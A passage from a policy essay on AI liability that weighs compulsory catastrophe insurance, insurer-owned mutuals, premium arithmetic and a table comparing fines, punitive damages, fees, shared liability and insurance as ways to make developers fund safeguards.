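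Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also relies on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold the first developer liable, its rivals have little to fear.

### When insurers reduce risk

A developer that has to buy insurance must persuade an insurer that its models are safe. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer that dismissed the danger would still have to satisfy a more cautious insurer. A developer couldn't deploy a model if it could neither get affordable cover nor raise enough capital from investors to insure itself.

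Insurance can also make companies less careful. Trout (2025) argues that insurers may more than offset this by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover bad practices. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. But other insurers have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

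Trout thinks a broad requirement to carry about $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries known as captives. Trout would prefer to require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that isn't a captive.

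Insurers probably wouldn't offer that much on their own. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a few to sell policies of a few hundred million dollars, with annual premiums of about 6% to 10% of the amount covered. He expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million. The government could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies pool the risk if the developers didn't form one. A mutual could borrow engineers from the developers and invest in research that benefits all of them.

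Two billion dollars is still tiny compared with the largest possible harm, which limits how much premiums can deter. Skipping the safeguards adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that the insurer has to pay $2 billion, so a fair premium rises by $2 million. The developer also risks its own $100 billion, which adds $100 million in expected losses. The total expected cost of $102 million is still well below the $200 million the developer saves. Even $20 billion of cover, which Trout considers the upper limit of commercial insurance, would raise the total only to $120 million.

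An insurer could have a much larger effect by refusing to cover a developer that skipped the safeguards. If the law required insurance, the developer couldn't operate. In this example, insurance works mainly as a private licensing system, and its value depends on whether the insurer knows which safeguards to require.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are skeptical of this approach. They draw on the record of cyber insurance, and Trout summarizes their argument as showing how hard it will be for insurers to price a particular AI company's risk. Trout replies that insurers can still require good practices, and that even crude premiums would discourage developers from expanding too fast. Experience suggests that insurers price known risks fairly well, even when the probabilities are uncertain. They do badly with risks they haven't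 considered, such as terrorism before September 11, 2001.

The insurance market for AI agents is still undeveloped. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most insurance for AI agents is "silent", meaning that older policies may cover them without mentioning them or pricing the risk. Insurers are now starting to exclude AI. Loss records soon go out of date, because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from many customers at once.

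According to the report, insurers could still provide billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they cooperate. For the largest risks, such as a loss of control over AI, it suggests a mutual insurer owned by developers, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

None of these proposals replaces liability. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), on the Institute for Law & AI's website, argue that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they do. If a company doesn't owe anything for a harm, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and so has no reason to charge for the risk.

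### How the proposals compare with a fine for the act

The table compares the proposals with a fine for skipping the $200 million safeguards. It assumes a 50% chance of catching a developer that skips them and a 10% chance of a successful lawsuit over a smaller accident.

| Proposal | What someone must observe | Who estimates the risk | Assets needed | If no harm ever appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
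| Act-based fine | The missing safeguards | A regulator or legislature | $400 million | The fine still applies |
| Weil's punitive damages | A smaller harm, its cause and its link to a catastrophe | A jury, with expert witnesses | $2 billion | The developer pays nothing |
| Government fee | The training run, and the safeguards if the fee is to reward them | Surveyed experts | $500 million, to pay the fee | The developer has already paid |
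| Shared liability | The catastrophe and who caused it; rivals must also see the missing safeguards | Rival developers | $200 billion across the industry | Nobody pays |
| Compulsory insurance | Proof of cover; the insurer must also see the safeguards | The insurer | $200 billion including the cover, unless the insurer insists on the safeguards | The developer still pays premiums |

Shared liability and insurance premiums still depend on the catastrophe happening, so they don't reduce the total amount that must be at stake. They only let other companies supply part of that amount. The other three proposals can work with far less money because they charge the developer in situations that are more likely than a catastrophe.

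The act-based fine is the simplest option when a regulator knows that a precaution is worthwhile and can check for it. Punitive damages are more useful when the right precaution is unknown, since a developer can reduce the damages it would owe by finding one. A government could use both if it reduced the fine enough to avoid charging twice for the same risk.
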